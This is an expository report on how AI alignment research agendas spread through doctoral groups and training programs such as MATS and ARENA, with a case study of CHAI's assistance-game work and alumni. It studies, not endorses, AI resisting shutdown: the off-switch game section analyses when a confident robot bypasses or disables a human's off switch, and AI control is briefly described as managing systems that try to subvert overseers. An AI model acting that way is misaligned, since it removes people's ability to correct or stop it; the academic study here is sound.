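# Doctoral Groups and Training Programs as Carriers of AI Alignment Research Agendas

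## How research agendas pass from mentors to trainees, and how to tell whether they did

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend. The field is young, and its researchers disagree about where the main difficulty lies. Some expect that people will fail to specify what they want, while others worry more about a capable system misleading whoever checks its work. Each view tends to come with a research program, called an agenda, that has its own methods, account of the problem and idea of progress.

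Debate is a compact example of a research agenda. Researchers who work on it start from the problem that AI systems will do work too difficult for people to check unaided. They have two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either, in the hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one when an opponent is looking for flaws. They count it as progress when judges reach the right answer more often with a debate than without, or when someone proves that the honest side wins under stated conditions. A researcher who accepts the problem but rejects the hope will look for another form of scalable oversight, the field's name for methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check themselves.

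Many agendas began with one person or one group. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, is known for assistance games, models in which a machine helps a person whose goals it must infer. New researchers often enter the field by studying under such a group, or through a short program that pairs them with an established researcher. Agendas could plausibly spread through this apprenticeship, down a lineage, or chain of researchers linked by advising or mentoring. Testing this requires finding out what former trainees work on now. The results are hard to interpret, because a student who works on the teacher's problem may have picked the teacher because of that problem.

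### Where one agenda stops and the next begins

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual map of the field, gives in its *Methodology* three possible grounds for treating a body of work as one agenda: similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The 2025 edition has about 70 agendas, which differ greatly in kind. The "circuits" work at Anthropic, a frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most capable AI models), is highly coherent. "Iterative alignment", the correction of models' behaviour by repeated further training, is enormous and has no leader. Many entries were split and merged during compilation. The edition also replaces the previous year's main division, between "control" and "understanding", with one between black-box methods, which work on a model's behaviour, and white-box methods, which work on its internals.

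The three grounds can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Suppose a debate researcher's former student now trains AI systems to write critiques that help people grade difficult answers. She shares her teacher's aim and uses a related method, but they may have no collaborators in common. She would then still be in the agenda judged by her aims, but not by her collaborators. Agenda names are also a poor guide. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the first edition of the map, criticized the field for having no common knowledge of which agendas people had abandoned and which they had only renamed.

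### Doctorates, mentored programs, bootcamps and fellowships

A doctorate gives a mentor the longest influence over a trainee. *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, from the US government's statistical centre for science and engineering (NCSES), reports that the 2,595 people who earned these doctorates in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral program. UC Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences (EECS) sets a normal time of 5.5 to 6 years. Its *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024) says that doctoral students generally explore for two semesters and then settle on a research adviser, who supervises and evaluates their research and decides when the thesis is ready. Summer money generally comes through the adviser. Students can have a co-adviser or switch advisers, and quite a few switch between the master's degree and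 the doctorate, though the department admits that leaving someone who has invested in them "can be awkward".

MATS places newcomers with established researchers for about three months. It planned on 120 fellows and 100 mentors for its summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, and it sorts fellows into streams, each led by one mentor or one team of mentors. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, which guarantees about twelve hours over twelve weeks. The autumn cohort has less because it lasts ten weeks, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026). But much of the apprenticeship happens later, in a funded extension of 6 to 12 months that about 75% of fellows go on to. *Applying to MATS* (2026) estimates that the extension makes up some 60% of all fellows' time in the program.

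ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London for around 30 people. Participants mostly work in pairs through set exercises on interpretability, reinforcement learning and model evaluation, with help from teaching assistants. During the exercises, they have no mentor with a research agenda to pass on. *ARENA 9.0 Call for Applicants* (2026) places mentorship in the last week, when participants do a research project. The choice of exercises means the course is not neutral between agendas, but participants are not asked to join one.

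Fellowships differ widely, and a laboratory that supplies mentors and priorities has far more say over the topic than a foundation that pays a student's university bills. Anthropic pays its fellows for four months to do an empirical project that fits the company's research priorities, with its researchers as mentors, and adds about $15,000 a month for computing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, pays for five years of a doctorate. At universities in the US, UK or Canada, its money covers tuition, fees and stipend up to $40,000 a year, with $10,000 more for research expenses, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*.

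### The channels

The most direct way to pass on an agenda is to choose the trainee's topic, and mentors at MATS do this to very different degrees. In one stream, on benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity, the mentors assign the direction and the trainee decides on tactics. A mentor in AI control (research on getting useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to subvert their overseers) proposes several projects and also hears the trainees' ideas. In agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason, one mentor talks through his current research with the trainees and aims to settle on a topic by the second week. The "megastream" is a coalition of mentors in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects to trainees, who try some out for about a week and state their preferences.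 Whoever pitched a project becomes its main mentor. Because these trainees choose largely from projects that mentors proposed, their topic during the program is weak evidence of what they would have picked on their own.

Joint papers are a second way agendas pass from mentors to trainees. A paper written with a mentor gives the trainee results to extend and a reputation in that subject, which make the next paper on it easier to write than a paper on anything else. Megastream trainees frequently get funding and mentorship after the program to finish their projects, which usually end in a paper with the trainee as first or joint first author. These papers also make it harder to tell whether a trainee has adopted the agenda, because they can appear many months after the training and may only show that the trainee was finishing earlier work.

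Much of what trainees learn never appears in papers. By working beside a researcher, they develop a sense of which results are surprising and when to give up on an experiment, which sociologists of science call tacit knowledge. Fellows pick up something similar in their first weeks at MATS, when, according to *Applying to MATS*, they learn how their mentor prefers to work and what "good progress" looks like on an open-ended question. Not every mentor finds this easy to teach. Arthur Conmy, who runs an interpretability stream, tells applicants that he finds it easier to steer projects than to teach someone from scratch how to execute them fast. Trainees could keep this kind of taste after they move on to other topics.

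The mentor's opinion has formal weight in the next stage, references and hiring. For the MATS extension, a fellow needs the mentor's endorsement and a good score in a double-blind review. People from the megastream often find long-term jobs at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI, where researchers who pitch its projects also work. A job can keep someone working on an agenda without changing their convictions, because the team that hired them works on it.

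The last channel is the trainee's social circle. MATS fellows share an office, meals and housing. ARENA shares a London building with Apollo Research, which works on AI safety, and several other training programs. These contacts can lead a trainee away from the mentor's agenda as easily as towards it, since *Applying to MATS* lists a deeper understanding of other agendas among the benefits of living and working together.

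Nearly all of this comes from the programs' own descriptions of how they operate. They are good evidence that the channels exist but poor evidence of how much passes through each one, which has to be judged from what alumni did afterwards.

### Four outcomes

An alumnus has *continued* if their recent main work pursues the mentor's agenda, either under the same name or with the same methods. They have *adapted* it if they apply the mentor's problem or method to a different kind of system or question. For example, a student who learned to infer the goals of a person steering a robot might now infer the goals of a person typing to a chatbot. Someone who works on a different AI safety agenda has *moved within safety*, and someone whose main work is no longer on AI safety has *left*.

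"Recent main work" means most of what the person has been doing lately, so a single paper left over from work with a former mentor does not count. Mentors also change direction, so the relevant agenda is the one the mentor pursued while the trainee was there.

Even with these rules, the count depends on how broadly one defines an agenda. For example, a mentor in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, might teach the complete reverse-engineering of small networks. An alumnus might then build probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to detect when it is lying. If interpretability is a single agenda, the alumnus has continued it. But Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) treats work like the alumnus's as a separate agenda, with an estimated 30 to 60 full-time researchers,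 and defines it by contrast with complete reverse-engineering. By that classification, the alumnus has adapted the mentor's agenda or moved to a different one.

Whether a trainee has continued a mentor's agenda can depend on how broad the categories are. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, groups inverse reinforcement learning (inferring what someone wants from how they act), reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers) and constitutional AI (training a model against written principles) under value learning and specification. In a category that broad, a student of assistance games who now tunes chatbots on user ratings has continued the agenda, but under narrower categories the same student has at most adapted it.

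### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A mentor has had 15 trainees, and some years later 3 of them (20%) pursue her agenda, compared with 2% of researchers in the whole field. Her trainees are therefore ten times as likely as researchers in general to work on it. Luck is a poor explanation, because if each trainee had an independent 2% chance of pursuing it, three or more of the 15 would do so only about three times in a thousand.

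The 20 applicants she rejected by the narrowest margin resembled the people she accepted in ability and interests, but she taught them nothing. Three of them pursue her agenda anyway.

| Group (invented) | People | Pursue the agenda | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole field | – | – | 2% |
| Rejected, near the cut-off | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Trained | 15 | 3 | 20% |

Applicants who narrowly missed a place are 7.5 times as likely as the field at large to work on the agenda (15% against 2%), without any training. Training can therefore account for only the remaining factor of 1.33 (20% against 15%) in the tenfold difference. At the 15% rate, we would expect 2.25 of the 15 trainees to continue without the mentor's help. Three continued, so she accounts for less than one of them. Even that estimate is shaky with groups this small. If one more trainee had left the agenda, the trained group's rate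 would have been 13%, below that of the rejected applicants.

The comparison uses applicants near the cut-off, where acceptance is closer to random, because the full set of rejected applicants would include people with little preparation or only a passing interest. However, it measures the effect of training only on borderline candidates, who may gain more or less from it than the strongest ones. Rejected applicants may also pick up the same agenda in another program, which would make training look less effective than it is. The method requires the program's own ranking of its applicants.

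Without such a ranking, only the comparison against the field remains, and the field's share is itself hard to estimate. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimates that 2 to 20 full-time researchers work on that agenda, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones. If the invented 2% were equally uncertain, it could be anywhere from 0.6% to 6%, and the factor of ten could be anywhere from 33 down to about 3.

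The result also depends on how broadly the agenda is defined. If a wider definition counts 5 of the 15 trainees as continuing the agenda, their share rises to 33%. But that definition also covers more of the field, which might rise to 12%, and the ratio between the two shares would then drop to 2.8. A broad definition can therefore make a mentor's influence look larger in a list of alumni but smaller against a baseline. The same definition has to apply to both the trainees and the field.

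### Three traps

Selection effects are differences between trainees and others that existed before the training began, and the example shows how much they can explain. Applicants to MATS choose streams by the research that interests them, in a process the program compares to applying to doctoral supervisors. UC Berkeley EECS advises new doctoral students to read professors' web pages and sit in on their group meetings before choosing one. Mentors then choose among the people interested in working with them. Selection continues after admission. Since the MATS extension requires a mentor's endorsement, a comparison of fellows who stayed a year with fellows who stayed three months would partly reflect which fellows the mentors preferred.

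Alumni surveys can also mislead when mostly successful alumni reply. *Applying to MATS* puts the share of alumni who work directly in AI safety or security at about 80%, but gives neither a method nor a response rate. If, to use invented figures again, 60 of 100 alumni reply and 48 of them work in safety, the survey result is 80%. If only 40% of the 40 who didn't reply work in safety, the true figure is 64%. The date of the survey matters as well. The outcomes in *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report*, which covers a course that ended in June 2026, include eight participants who were applying for alignment jobs and five who planned to. A figure for work in AI safety also combines the first three outcomes, so a program could place 80% of its people in the field without any of them continuing a mentor's agenda.

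The third trap is mistaking a field-wide shift for a mentor's influence or a student's rejection of it. A doctoral student who began with simulated robots and graduated into work on language models may have rejected the adviser's agenda, or may have followed most of machine learning. Likewise, a trainee who stays with an agenda while it booms may be following the field rather than the mentor. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimates that the field grows around 20% a year. At that rate it would nearly triple over a 5.7-year doctorate, so the share of researchers on any one agenda could be quite different by the time a student graduates. A fairer comparison is with people who entered the field in the same year under other mentors.

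## The Center for Human-Compatible AI: assistance games and its doctoral alumni

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded CHAI in 2016 to change what AI researchers set out to build. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. As a warning against this model, Russell (2020) argues in *Progress Report* that social media systems that maximize "engagement" have pushed users towards extremes. His alternative has three principles: the machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer, it is explicitly uncertain what they prefer, and it treats their behaviour as evidence of their preferences. People don't have to specify the full objective in advance, because the machine keeps receiving information about their preferences while it runs.

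### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) formalized these principles mathematically. Dylan Hadfield-Menell wrote it as a doctoral student with his three advisers: Russell, Anca Dragan (who works on human-robot interaction) and Pieter Abbeel (who works on robot learning). In its model, a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the human knows. The robot has to work out the goal from the human's actions.

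Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as she would alone, while the machine watches. Hadfield-Menell and his advisers proved that she can generally do better when the machine is there to help, because she can also choose her actions to teach it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), another paper from the center, gives an example from a cooking task. The person picks an ingredient that narrows down the recipe without settling it, and then waits. Waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here adding another ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot.

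The robot's side of the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which some relevant information is hidden from the decision-maker, in this case the person's goal. Solving POMDPs exactly takes a lot of computation, which kept early assistance games small, and the cooking paper acknowledged that value alignment in the real world was still far off. Another weakness of early solutions was their assumption that the human player was perfectly rational and could coordinate with the robot in advance. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Jaime Fernández Fisac, Vael Gates, Hadfield-Menell and others replaced her with a cognitive science model of a person who teaches imperfectly, and designed the robot to account for the fact that she is trying to teach.

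### The off-switch game

The center's best-known result concerns whether a machine will let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot is considering an action that could be good or bad for a human, and it knows only the probabilities. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or announce its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

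Suppose a gardening robot is deciding whether to cut down an old hedge (the numbers here are invented). It assigns a 70% chance to the owner wanting the hedge gone, in which case cutting it is worth 10 to her, and a 30% chance to her being fond of it, in which case cutting it is worth −15. If the robot cuts at once, the expected value to her is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5. If it waits, she lets it cut in the first case and switches it off in the second, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Waiting is better by 4.5, the expected loss that the off switch prevents.

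The paper's theorem generalizes this. With a rational human, the gain from waiting is the smaller of two quantities: the expected good from the action when it is good (7 here) and the expected harm when it is bad (4.5). The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks both cases are possible.

| Robot's confidence that she wants the hedge gone | Cut at once | Wait, owner never errs | Wait, owner errs 10% of the time |
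|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7.0 | 5.85 |
| 98% | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8.79 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.0 |

The last column assumes that the owner makes the wrong choice one time in ten, whatever she wants. The unsure robot still waits, and would do so until she erred about 39% of the time. The robot that is 98% confident would wait only if she erred less than about 3% of the time, so it bypasses her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, and find the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability. They think bypassing a person is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

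The human's choice also has to depend on what is good for her. If the robot models her as pressing the switch at random, waiting is never better than the best of its other options. Russell admits that the robot's uncertainty also has to be well founded. A robot that starts from wrong assumptions and wrongly concludes that it knows her preferences perfectly can still resist being switched off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who communicates her preferences to a robot that estimates them by machine learning. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If she is less rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty does not guarantee that it will.

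### What else the students worked on

Students at the center worked on much besides assistance games. In the center's first four years, Adam Gleave, Michael Dennis, Russell and others showed that an opponent trained to exploit a strong game-playing agent can beat it with moves that look random. Other work was on how several AI systems with limited computing power could come to cooperate, and how people with different beliefs could share control of one system.

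The range of topics had widened by the next report. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, counts 54 papers between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. Daniel Filan studied whether trained neural networks divide into modules, Dennis worked on generating training environments automatically, and Smitha Milli studied what engagement on a platform reveals about its users' values. Dan Hendrycks built a broad test of language models' knowledge. One of the papers that did defend the founding idea, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, has ten authors, including Rohin Shah, Lawrence Chan and Dennis. None of these three now has a job that the center describes in terms of assistance games.

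*Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) lists assistance games as one of the center's five research areas, alongside recommender systems, adversarial robustness (whether AI systems withstand deliberate attempts to make them fail), multi-agent cooperation and the social effects of AI. The center's most publicized result that year was in adversarial robustness. Gleave, Dennis, Russell and others beat superhuman Go programs with a strategy that, in Russell's words, "no human would fall for".

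Russell co-wrote many of these papers, including Filan's on modules and Dennis's on training environments, so a student who moved from assistance games to adversarial attacks was still working on a topic their adviser also worked on. The center's research is so broad that it is hard to say what its agenda was for any one student. The outcomes below are therefore measured against assistance games, the agenda it was founded on.

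In 2020 and 2022, Russell wrote that his group had shown formally that "many settings explored by other AI safety research groups" fit inside the assistance-game framework. If so, a graduate who joined one of those groups might still count as continuing the agenda.

The detailed evidence for this is narrower than the claim. It consists of two frameworks, one of which treats many kinds of human feedback as choices that reveal a person's goals. By Russell's account, the two together cover a great many existing methods for learning rewards and preferences, but evaluating dangerous capabilities or reverse-engineering a network would not obviously fit. A framework can also describe a method without guiding the people who use it. In *AssistanceZero*, a paper from the center, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human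 feedback (RLHF). They object that RLHF does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about what its user wants, as Russell's second principle requires. Someone who trains chatbots with RLHF may therefore be using a method that fits the framework mathematically but is still a rival to it.

### Fifteen doctoral alumni

CHAI's *Our People* lists 15 former doctoral students. The narrow definition used here limits the agenda to assistance games, by name or by method. The broad definition includes any work on how AI systems can learn what people want, which is roughly what the center's two unifying frameworks cover.

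The advisers and posts in the table are those the center lists, and the thesis titles come from its 2022 report. "Possibly continued" means the person's profile describes work that would fit the broad definition, but that work may date from their student years. "Unclear" means the listed post doesn't show whether the person works on AI safety.

| Alumnus | Adviser named by the center | Thesis or doctoral work | Listed post | Narrow | Broad |
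|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh (2012–2017) | None; came from Shankar Sastry's lab and worked with Dragan | Autonomous systems, with people included in the models | Assistant professor, Stanford | Adapted | Continued |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2013–2020) | Dragan, Abbeel, Russell | *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* | Assistant professor, MIT | Continued | Continued |
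| Jaime Fernández Fisac (2013–2018) | None; worked with Dragan and Tom Griffiths | Safe robots; assistance games with a teaching human | Assistant professor, Princeton | Adapted | Continued |
| Rohin Shah (2014–2020) | None | *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* | Research scientist in AGI safety, Google DeepMind | Moved within safety | Possibly continued |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert (2015–2021) | None | Machine ethics and the politics of AI design | Chief executive, Hortus AI | Unclear | Unclear |
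| Thanard Kurutach (2016–2020) | Abbeel, Russell | *Learning, Planning, and Acting with Models* | Research scientist, Cruise (self-driving cars) | Left | Left |
| Vael Gates (2016–2021) | Griffiths | How people infer one another's beliefs and intentions | Head of community, FAR AI (AI safety research) | Moved within safety | Moved within safety |
| Michael Dennis (2016–2023) | None | Automatic generation of training environments | Researcher, Google DeepMind | Unclear | Unclear |
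| Adam Gleave (2017–2023) | None | Reward learning; attacks on game-playing agents | Founder, FAR AI | Moved within safety | Possibly continued |
| Smitha Milli (2017–2022) | None | Robot obedience; objectives for recommender systems | Research scientist, Meta | Adapted | Continued |
| Dan Hendrycks (2018–2022) | None | Models' behaviour on unfamiliar inputs; tests of their values | Director, Center for AI Safety | Moved within safety | Moved within safety |
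| Sam Toyer (2018–2024) | Russell | Learning by imitation | Model safety team, OpenAI | Moved within safety | Possibly continued |
| Olivia Watkins (2019–2024) | Abbeel, Trevor Darrell | Learning with a human in the loop | Technical staff, OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear |
| Daniel Filan (no dates) | Russell | Contracts as a model for alignment; later, how trained networks work | Research manager, MATS | Moved within safety | Moved within safety |
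| Lawrence Chan (no start date) | Dragan, Russell | Learning human preferences; later, interpretability | Technical staff, METR (tests of AI capabilities) | Moved within safety | Moved within safety |

Under the narrow definition, one of the 15 alumni (7%) continued the agenda, three adapted it, seven moved to other work in AI safety, one left, and three are unclear. Under the broad definition, four (27%) continued it, or seven (47%) if the old profiles are still accurate. The broad figures should be compared with a higher baseline, because many researchers who never studied at Berkeley also work on learning from human preferences. The narrow figure is based on one person, which is too few to support a comparison with the field.

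The label "moved" overstates how much some people in the middle group changed their research. Hendrycks's papers in the 2022 report are about robustness and measurement, and none is written with Russell or Dragan, so he never took up the agenda that the label implies he left. Neither of Watkins's two advisers was Russell or Dragan. The center names Russell as an adviser for only five of the 15 and names no adviser for eight, though those eight entries may simply omit the information. Of Russell's five, Hadfield-Menell continued, Filan, Chan and Toyer moved within safety, and Kurutach left.

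Filan and Chan changed direction before they left Berkeley. According to CHAI's *Spotlights*, Filan spent part of his second year comparing alignment with the problem of writing a contract for someone who works for you, a topic close to that of Hadfield-Menell's thesis. His later profile describes him as trying to understand how trained networks work. Chan had co-written a 2019 paper with Hadfield-Menell and Dragan on assisting people who are unsure of their own preferences. He then worked on adversarial training and interpretability at Redwood Research, and by January 2023 was evaluating language models at METR.

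### How far to trust the list

The headings on the center's page are newer than the text beneath them. Gates's heading lists a post at FAR AI, but the text describes Gates as about to start a postdoc at Stanford. The text on Hadfield-Menell says he "will be starting" at MIT in July 2021, though a 2025 paper confirms he is there. Shah's profile gives his newsletter over 600 subscribers, but it had more than 1,700 by September 2020, so the research interests in the profile are at least six years old. This is why there is a question over Shah, Gleave and Toyer. Any of the listed posts may also have changed, and the text still describes Chan and Filan as doctoral students.

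The alumni list is also incomplete. It omits Andrea Bajcsy, whom the 2023 report names among the center's recent graduates and who was by then a professor at Carnegie Mellon. If she has continued her doctoral work with Fisac and Dragan on robots that learn from people's physical corrections, she would belong beside Sadigh and Fisac in the table. The list also omits Paria Rashidinejad, a graduate whom the center lists as a research fellow. The table leaves out people on the list who did not earn a doctorate at the center, such as Alex Turner, a research fellow in 2022–2023.

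### Who kept the agenda

All four alumni who continued or adapted the agenda had worked with Dragan. Three came to assistance games through robotics, where machines misreading people's intentions is a routine engineering problem. This is some evidence that the center's work on human-robot interaction did more to pass on the agenda than the founder's general argument did. But Shah and Chan had also worked with Dragan, and both moved to other safety work.

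Three of the four (Sadigh, Hadfield-Menell and Fisac) began their doctorates in 2012 or 2013, before the center existed, so they can't have come to Berkeley to join it. Sadigh came to the center's work by collaborating with Dragan while in another professor's laboratory. Russell traces Fisac's interest to a course on human-compatible AI that he and Dragan taught in 2016. Shah started out in programming languages and joined the center in his fourth year. Because these students changed direction after they met the mentors, they are better evidence of influence than students who arrived already committed would be.

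Later students were more likely to have picked the center for its subject. By 2020, members of the admissions committee at Berkeley's AI laboratory had noticed more applicants naming CHAI in their statements. If selection explained who kept the agenda, later students should have held on to it more firmly, but the table shows the opposite. The early students also graduated earlier and took different jobs, however. All three professors in the table continued or adapted the agenda, and none of the four people at OpenAI or Google DeepMind clearly did. The group is too small to separate the effect of being early from that of having a professor's freedom to choose topics.

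### The second generation

At MIT, Hadfield-Menell has applied assistance games to language models. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue that conversation doesn't fit his 2016 paper's assumption that the person has one fixed goal drawn from a known list. Someone shopping for a cake may ask for ingredients, then specify vanilla for twelve people, and mention that it must be dairy-free only when the assistant asks. In their version of the game, the assistant tracks a set of goals that can grow and change as the person talks.

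No one can solve this game exactly, so researchers approximate it by prompting a language model. After each exchange, the model proposes candidate sets of goals in plain words and drops the unlikely ones. One version then ranks the rest by having the model compare them in pairs and judge which set better fits the conversation. Each comparison adds two points to the winner's win total and two to the loser's loss total, while ties add fewer points. A set with six points for wins and two for losses has an estimated win rate of 6/8, or 75%. The assistant acts on sets whose estimated rate is high and reasonably certain, and can ask the user about the others.

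Ma and colleagues tested the method on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding. The method matched users' intentions better than systems that kept no explicit list of goals. The users were simulated and a language model judged the results, although the researchers checked its judgments against human ratings. They do not claim that the method finds the best solution. The work continues the agenda by name and keeps its central idea of acting under uncertainty about a person's goals, but it keeps little of the 2016 proofs.

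The paper's two first authors, Rachel Ma and Jingyi Qu, belong to the same large MIT laboratory as Hadfield-Menell, but the paper doesn't identify their adviser. The third author, Andreea Bobu, had worked with Dragan and Fisac on models of human behaviour at Berkeley. Since half of the authors came from the same Berkeley circle, the paper is evidence of old Berkeley ties as much as of a new generation. One paper also can't show what a whole group works on. Hadfield-Menell's interests are wider, and he has also written about recommender systems with the center's researchers.

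There is less evidence about Princeton. Fisac started there in July 2021, and the center describes his research as combining safety analysis, machine learning and cognitive science so that robots can plan their interactions with people. He intended to study how AI systems can use models of human thinking to keep those interactions safe. By the center's count, 12 of his 21 papers between July 2016 and 2020 were directly relevant to its goals, and most of the others dealt with older notions of safety, such as avoiding collisions. These figures cover only Fisac's own work, mostly from his student years, and it remains an open question what his doctoral students work on.

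The clearest second generation is at Stanford. Erdem Bıyık took his doctorate there in 2022 under Sadigh, and the two had written with others on learning what people want from a mix of demonstrations and comparisons. He then spent a year at Berkeley as a postdoc with Russell and Dragan before becoming an assistant professor at the University of Southern California, where he aims to have robots learn actively from many kinds of human feedback. This lineage carried the adapted version of the agenda, about robots that infer preferences. The center counted 33 of Sadigh's 44 papers between July 2016 and 2020 as directly related to its goals, but it was choosing examples of its success and had a reason to count generously.

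### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues, a Berkeley team from the center that includes Russell and Dragan, set out to solve a far larger assistance game than any before it. Earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. In theirs, an assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. The building area is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each cell can hold one of ten block types, counting air. Either player can move, place a block or break one, which makes over 20,000 possible actions. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

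The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy by trial and error. A simulated person working alone made 200 building actions and finished about 71% of the house in the time allowed. The assistant trained with standard PPO built 0% of the house. The best PPO variant built 7% and reduced the person's actions only to 191. The researchers suggest that the assistant learns to do almost nothing because nearly every block it places early in training is wrong. The reward also depends on the human's moves, which adds noise.

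AssistanceZero separates predicting the person's goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by searching ahead through possible moves. That kind of search requires knowing the reward for each move and what will happen next, but both depend on the person's plan, which is hidden from the assistant. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to also predict which block belongs in each cell of the finished house and what the person will do next, and the search uses these predictions. With the same simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house, and she needed 158 actions, down from 200. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so the advantage doesn't come from extra computation at the time of use.

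All of this training depends on a simulated human, and if the simulation is poor, the assistant learns to help someone unlike real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulations. Those that acted to maximize reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly, while those that imitated recordings of five people predicted well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and finished 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people.

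They then compared their assistant with two others built the way companies build language-model assistants. One learned to predict a builder's next action by training on 10,000 simulated building sessions, as a code-completion tool trains on existing code. The other received further training, called supervised fine-tuning, to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant, with a simulated person | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
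|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction and supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The gap is large, but the comparison favours the new method. The expert examples for fine-tuning came from only nine building sessions, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation. The researchers also left out full RLHF, the method they hope to replace. They argue that raters could hardly judge a single move, since more than half of an assistant's actions are just walking. That is a fair reason, but it means the experiment shows AssistanceZero beating only the first stages of RLHF and doesn't test it against the full method.

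Sixteen people took part in the human study. After a practice build, each built the same house four more times, in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. Participants didn't know which assistant they had. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, the fine-tuned assistant's 1.7 and the human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

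A computer can check a Minecraft house block by block, but human preferences in general can't be checked this way. The study doesn't test the main safety argument for assistance games over RLHF, that an assistant rewarded for achieving a person's true goal has no reason to deceive them, because the assistant had little to gain from deception in this task. Nine years after the center's founding, the result shows that assistance games can work at a scale where critics had largely dismissed them, though in a task that suits them.

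Laidlaw and colleagues end by proposing a way to train language models that treats chat messages as moves. They would write down a large set of tasks a user might have in mind, then have one language model play the user while another judges whether the assistant completed the task. Such an assistant would have a reason to ask questions because it would be judged on the whole conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) similarly describes the user's intent in ordinary language and has a language model play the user. It subtracts a penalty for both sides' actions from the value of reaching the goal, so a clarifying question is worth asking only if the answer is likely to improve the outcome enough to justify the effort of giving it.

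## New York University: a language-evaluation group that turned to oversight, with two comparison groups

Samuel Bowman's group at New York University (NYU) spent about six years measuring how well computers understand language before it turned to alignment. Bowman finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2016, under Chris Potts and Chris Manning, and went straight to a faculty post at NYU. Because he changed agendas, some members of his group joined to study language and others to work on alignment, which allows a comparison that CHAI does not.

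### From language tests to alignment

Bowman's early work was on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He told Potts (2023), in *Podcast episode*, that the existing collections of examples were too small to train a neural network, so he and his advisers paid online workers to write new ones. They explained to workers that two sentences contradict each other if they can't both be captions for the same imagined photograph. The workers produced about 500,000 sentence pairs. Neural networks only matched older methods at first, but better designs appeared within a few months and eventually came close to Bowman's guess at human accuracy.

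He didn't think these systems were as good as their scores suggested. Most of the sentences described scenes like people playing with dogs on a beach, and a model could do well by memorizing facts about such scenes. At NYU, he and Adina Williams repeated the exercise with ten kinds of text, including news articles and phone calls. They trained systems on five of these and tested them on all ten. To his surprise, the systems did about as well on the five unfamiliar kinds as on the others.

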